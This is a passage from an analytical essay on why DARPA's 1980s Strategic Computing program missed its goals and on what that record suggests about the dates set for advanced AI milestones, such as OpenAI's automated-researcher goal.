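0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Planners could therefore be unbiased about every part, and right that each would probably work, but still be wrong to expect a working system. The effect on dates is even larger. If each part has an even chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five will is only about 3 percent.

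The parts of Strategic Computing were not fully independent. Faster computers would have helped several of them at once, and budget cuts hurt several at once. If all five parts always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all five succeeding would stay at 0.7, so the true figure for this example is between 0.17 and 0.7.

This explanation fits the results well. DARPA partly reached 14 of the 24 working capabilities, as one would expect if some parts worked and others did not. A July 1983 draft of the plan acknowledged that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", and even one breakthrough is hard to schedule. DARPA also had to join the parts together. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long.

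### From small problems to large ones

The planners in 1983 knew that expert systems worked with about 2,000 rules, and expected faster computers to make much larger systems possible. But some difficulties, such as conflicts between rules, appear only at a larger scale. *ARPA and SCI* points out that expert systems also struggled with images and sound, which do not come as neat facts.

DARPA met many of its early goals and few of its later ones, as we would expect if planners extrapolated too far from small cases. Budget cuts in the middle of the program could also explain this pattern. Funding for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986, and the vehicle and battle-management programs did not get some of the parallel computers they expected.

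A rough calculation shows how much delay the cuts could explain. If a program gets a quarter less money each year, it needs a third longer to spend the same total:

1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33

That is enough to account for the late obstacle test, but nowhere near enough for the scout vehicle's ratio of at least 4.8.

### Betting on one method

All three military applications in the 1983 plan depended on expert systems. For eight of the 14 missed goals in the table, DARPA planned to rely largely or partly on rules written by people. When this method failed to scale up, no other method was ready to replace it.

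Stephen Squires ran the computer-architecture program differently. He paid for several designs, gave new ideas small budgets, and increased funding only if a design looked likely to work at a larger scale. He liked to change one component at a time so engineers could tell what had made the difference. When his budget fell, he could drop designs such as Columbia University's DADO and still have others to develop.

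None of the four computing targets is an outright miss. Squires had an easier problem, because chips were improving throughout the industry and nobody had to discover a new principle to make computers faster. But the expert-system work could still have used his approach.

### What the plans left out

DARPA also underestimated some technologies. Strategic Computing included little work on neural networks, which later did much of what its planners had wanted from expert systems. The misjudgment was understandable because neural networks had few practical successes in 1983.

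Computer networking was different. Kahn's background was in networks, so he hardly needed persuading that they mattered. Networking research continued, but according to *ARPA and SCI*, Barry Leiner, who managed it at DARPA, kept it largely separate because he did not need the money and feared attention from members of Congress looking for something to cut.

The plan's bottom layer also included MOSIS, a service that made computer chips for researchers. Researchers could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Over its lifetime it contributed to several important processor designs, but it got far less attention than the driverless vehicle.

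These cases suggest that the planners were too confident in particular methods, rather than optimistic about technology in general. DARPA made a similar mistake much later, when it doubted that statistical methods could do as well as they did on commonsense questions and mathematics.

### Were the goals targets or forecasts?

A manager can set a difficult goal to make people try harder without expecting them to reach it, so missing such a goal is not evidence of bad judgment. Kahn had a similar view of research, and the 1983 plan described its schedules as a "technology envelope" that would stay open to new opportunities.

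However, DARPA also used the dates as forecasts. It asked specialists for realistic estimates, then scheduled applications around computers and software that did not yet exist. If its planners had thought one of these had only a 30 percent chance of arriving on time, they should have arranged a substitute, but the plan left that to each application's manager.

DARPA planned for failure in the AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built complete systems for the final, so it could get a useful result even if most of them did badly.

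### How often should DARPA fail?

An agency that takes large risks should miss many of its goals. If DARPA met nearly all of them, Congress could fairly ask why the army, navy and air force were not doing the work themselves.

The Defense Science Board's *Investment Strategy for DARPA* (1999) treats some failures as acceptable, for example when a problem is too hard, a technology is immature or a better solution appears. It blames other failures on management problems, including changing objectives, pressure for early demonstrations and the lack of clear criteria for ending a program. By this standard, the general expert system was mostly an acceptable failure. The Autonomous Land Vehicle faced a very hard problem, but it also suffered from pressure for demonstrations.

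The board thought DARPA was taking too few risks. It supported a plan to put 60 percent of the agency's investment into high-risk projects with a high military payoff, 20 percent into longer-term research, and 20 percent into near-term, lower-risk work. It tried to measure the existing balance, but the data were too subjective to settle the question. Still, the board's view is a reason not to assume that every DARPA failure resulted from taking big risks.

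### Are these programs typical?

Historians have written far more about Strategic Computing than about most DARPA programs, partly because it promised so much. Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson (2001), in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, avoided this selection bias by following 18 programs that DARPA started in fiscal year 1991, whatever their outcome. Twelve of them, or 67 percent, passed a product on to the military.

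Half of the 18 were consortia with industry or programs designed to get a technology into use. Without these, the success rate was 5 of 9, or 56 percent. Industry's success rate for projects at a similar stage was about 18 to 25 percent, though selling a product and supplying an army are hard to compare. DARPA paid for the study, which counted adoption by a major program still in development as a success.

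Richardson and colleagues found that their earlier list of DARPA's successes from the 1990s had included only half of the successes from the 1991 programs. Companies often pass the technology along without crediting DARPA, and program managers leave before anyone records the result. The best-known cases may therefore make the agency look less successful than it is.

A transition rate does not measure whether DARPA kept its promises. FRESH counts as a successful transition because the Navy used it, even though most of the battle-management goal went unmet.

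Later audits did not produce a reliable rate either. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between 2010 and 2014, but GAO could not determine how many had led to transitions because DARPA's definitions were inconsistent. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives the example of a project to stop sea life from growing on ships. DARPA counted it as a transition, but GAO did not because the project's funding had ended.

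GAO examined ten of the programs more closely and found that the most important factors in a successful transition were demand from the military or industry and a link to research DARPA had long supported. Both were usually visible at the start. GAO also found that transition was a secondary priority for DARPA, and recommended regular reviews of each program's transition plans. The Defense Department declined to require these reviews.

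Lower risk probably explains some of the higher rates elsewhere. In 2013, GAO found that Defense Department programs set up to move technology into use reported an average transition rate of more than 70 percent. Most worked with fairly mature technologies.

### How much can 50 goals prove?

The table lists 50 goals from only 12 programs, and 35 of the goals come from the 1983 plan. A single bad decision, such as relying on expert systems, could have caused several missed goals.

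If the 46 verdicts were independent, DARPA's hit rate of 22 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 36 percent. That would be just enough to conclude that DARPA did worse than ordinary forecasts, which have a hit rate of 38 to 39 percent. If the verdicts carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval widens to about 9 to 43 percent, and the conclusion no longer holds.

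The programs that began after 2000 provide even less evidence of a bias. DARPA met 4 of these programs' 13 goals with a verdict (31 percent). The mathematics goal may turn out to have been far too easy.

### Which biases survive the objections?

The best-supported bias is that DARPA's planners in 1983 expected too much of whole systems because the individual parts looked promising. Deliberate ambition does not explain this well, because an agency that knew the odds were poor would not have made its applications depend on so many unproven parts that had no substitutes. Overconfidence in expert systems also remains plausible, for the same reason.

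The one-sided delays are harder to interpret. The dates fit three explanations: the planning fallacy, selling the program to Congress, and deliberately ambitious targets. Telling them apart requires knowing how likely the planners privately thought each goal was. If they gave the scout vehicle a 70 percent chance, they were too optimistic. If they gave it 10 percent, they were being ambitious if they said so, but selling if they let Congress believe it was likely. The 1983 plan contains no probabilities, and memories collected after the results were known are a poor substitute.

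## What does this record say about forecasts of advanced AI?

AI companies now set themselves goals with dates, much as DARPA did in 1983. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If DARPA's record on complete systems is a good guide, OpenAI will probably reach this goal many years late. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so whether to expect a delay depends on which past cases are most like this one.

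### Reasons to use DARPA's record

The people setting the dates today have incentives similar to those in 1983. Robert Kahn got his dates from researchers who hoped for DARPA funding. OpenAI's dates come from executives who need investors and who recruit people partly by appealing to the company's ambitions.

DARPA met over half of its demonstration goals but hardly any of its goals for working capabilities. AI companies also have impressive demonstrations, but current AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) have similarly uneven abilities. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), and an automated researcher would need to do both.

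New technology also takes time to change how people live and work. Driverless taxis opened to the public 13 years after DARPA's Urban Challenge. When computers learned to converse like people, "daily life just kept going", according to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. However, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected.

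### Reasons not to

Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over its whole life. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, so they took in $1 billion in less than four days, or its equivalent in about ten days with a rough adjustment for inflation. Revenue is not research spending, and investors can lose confidence just as Congress can. But a shortage of computers is much less likely to stop a promising idea today than it was in 1986.

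The technology is also more general than it was in 1983, when each application needed its own rules and a better ship-scheduling program did not improve a driverless vehicle. Companies now train one large neural network to write code, prove theorems and answer email, and improving the network often improves its performance on all of these tasks. The parts of a system therefore tend to improve together, which weakens the argument that a system with five uncertain parts will probably fail.

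Users test the products every day. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's engineers could prepare for each demonstration, but millions of people give chatbots tasks that no engineer has seen, and many will switch to a competitor if the results are bad. This daily use is closer to how the Navy tested FRESH, DARPA's most successful application of the 1980s. It is weaker evidence of how the products handle rare and dangerous situations, which ordinary users seldom create.

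Finally, AI now helps to build better AI, which DARPA's expert systems never did much. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

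The 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. Still, even a modest effect of this kind could mean that later goals are met sooner.

DARPA's record is a reasonable reference class for forecasting robots and military adoption of AI, but a weaker one for software that a company can improve and release within months.

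### Early predictions of human-level AI

DARPA's goals mostly concerned particular military tasks. Predictions of *human-level AI*, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, have a separate record.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the 1950s. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. About 36 percent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that few people will remember a failed prediction. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time horizons looked much like those of the rest.

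They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet that recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Some people also appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

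When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, the groups did differ:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the pattern is plausible. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose a career building it, and AI Impacts adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Both effects probably apply to the leaders of AI companies too.

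Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether AI researchers had been as overoptimistic as their reputation suggests. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that expected it within a couple of decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems. Strategic Computing's planners did not predict human-level AI, so the program's failure is poor evidence of how accurate such predictions are.

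Some famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other serious errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent made the mistaken forecast that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

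### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2021, forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. Most of the clearest cases involve mathematics or programming:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051 | About 2025 |
| Professional forecasters, 2021 | About 13% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, by mid-2022 | 50% |
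| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a much harder test, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI can do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
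| Superforecasters on the panel | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

*Superforecasters* are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The 2016 dates come from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 2021 contest. Jacob Steinhardt, who organized that contest, held another for 2023. Forecasters again expected slower progress than occurred, and AI experts were even further off.

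The December 2024 survey had the largest error. More than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 29 years, but AI reached the milestone in 1.8 years, a slip ratio of about 0.06 (1.8 ÷ 29).

Even OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant discoveries. In November 2025, it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Its own system solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year later, which gives a slip ratio of at most 0.4.

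Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, because both double the score, so a forecast that adds another two points each time will be far too low.

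These results probably exaggerate how much forecasters usually underestimate the speed of progress. A forecast for 2054 can be shown to be too slow by 2026, but it can't yet be shown to be too fast. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test because their dates are so close, and they were also mostly too slow.

Progress in the physical world has been less surprising. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about mid-2021, which did not happen, although they were much too pessimistic about mathematics. This fits DARPA's experience with the scout vehicle, which was among its most delayed goals.

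Surveys about human-level AI are hard to interpret. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that between two surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The later survey's median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Some delay between having the technology and using it everywhere is reasonable, but a 69-year gap suggests that many people's answers depended on how the question was worded.

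### Forecasts that were too fast

Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early, as DARPA did, though by a smaller margin. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, a slip ratio of one to three.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher result. By August 2026, it had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses, including predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions, and five is a very small sample.

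The most useful case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own numbers and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 percent. If progress continues at the same pace, the slip ratio is:

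1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3, or 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5

The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s forecasts varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses METR's assessment to argue that AI is now speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better versions of themselves.) Lifland and Kokotajlo found this part of the scenario behind schedule, but they were grading predictions for 2025. Both could be right if the acceleration came mainly in 2026. METR also studied only one company, so its result is not enough to overturn the broader grading.

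### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

OpenAI's goals are the closest modern equivalent of DARPA's. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the company promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company might fail completely at these goals, a blunter warning than any in DARPA's 1983 plan.

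OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that its own measurements showed it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI published more figures in November, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes. They show how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them without any help:

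| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The figures also stop at eight hours, while the definition includes tasks lasting days and does not specify how often the intern has to succeed.

The goal counts as a hit, with a slip ratio of about 1.0, because its wording is modest and allows for human direction. OpenAI's researchers also clearly use the system. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and few of DARPA's systems ever had users this committed. But the verdict is provisional because, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded itself. If the goal had required the intern to finish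 most half-day tasks alone, OpenAI would have missed it, based on the October figures.

The goal for 2028 is much harder. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, and Harvey describes one that could handle entire projects. But in September, OpenAI described a researcher working "under human supervision". OpenAI should specify before the deadline whether that means occasional approval or daily corrections, because the answer could decide whether the goal was met. An outside evaluator should judge the result, especially since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

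The recent trend gives some support to OpenAI's date. For tasks of two to four hours, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, or about 2.85 times. If they kept rising at that rate for the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028, they would reach:

0.85 × 2.85^(17/7) ≈ 11

That is a success rate of about 92 percent, but it is extrapolated from only two measurements and applies to tasks that a person has already chosen and defined. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents still had poor research judgment, and planning made up a tiny share of the agents' work.

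There are also signs of progress on the harder part. OpenAI's researchers said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but the company's coding agent helped with important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task, working from a broad instruction under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

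### Adjusting the date for 2028

A slip ratio can turn a company's date into a more realistic one:

adjusted date = date the goal was set + slip ratio × years planned

OpenAI set its goal in October 2025 for March 2028, which is 2.4 years. If the right slip ratio is 1.5, the researcher will take 3.6 years and arrive around the middle of 2029. Other reference classes give very different answers:

| Reference class | Slip ratio | Adjusted date |
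|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 forecast of discoveries | 0.4 at most | October 2026 or earlier |
| DARPA's demonstrations | 1.0 | March 2028 |
| *AI 2027* | 1.3–1.5 | Late 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Company leaders' short-term forecasts | 1–3 | March 2028 to late 2032 |
| DARPA's working capabilities | At least 4.0 | Mid-2035 or later |

The two DARPA figures are medians. The figure for demonstrations comes from ten goals, and the figure for working capabilities comes from only five, because most of the others have no ratio for the whole goal.

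The earliest date in the table has already passed without an automated researcher. Of the 2.4 years, 1.1 had passed by December 2026, so the slip ratio is at least 1.1 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.46. The automated researcher could still arrive early, but not as early as the discoveries did.

Of these classes, *AI 2027* deserves the most weight because its predictions cover the same technology and some of the same companies. Weighting it most heavily points to an automated researcher around 2029. But most of its graded predictions were about test scores, money and computing power, while an automated researcher is a complete system that has to work reliably. DARPA did worst at goals of that kind, so forecasts should include a substantial chance of a much later date.

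The researcher will probably arrive within a year or two of OpenAI's date, but if some essential part turns out to be missing, it could take until the mid-2030s or longer. Stating both possibilities is more informative than averaging the two classes. Giving *AI 2027* a weight of 70 percent and DARPA's working capabilities 30 percent produces a date of about 2031, which neither class supports.

The weight given to DARPA's record should also depend on the goal. If OpenAI had promised that an army would rely on its automated researcher by March 2028, that record would deserve much more weight, because military adoption has often taken many years even when the technology worked.
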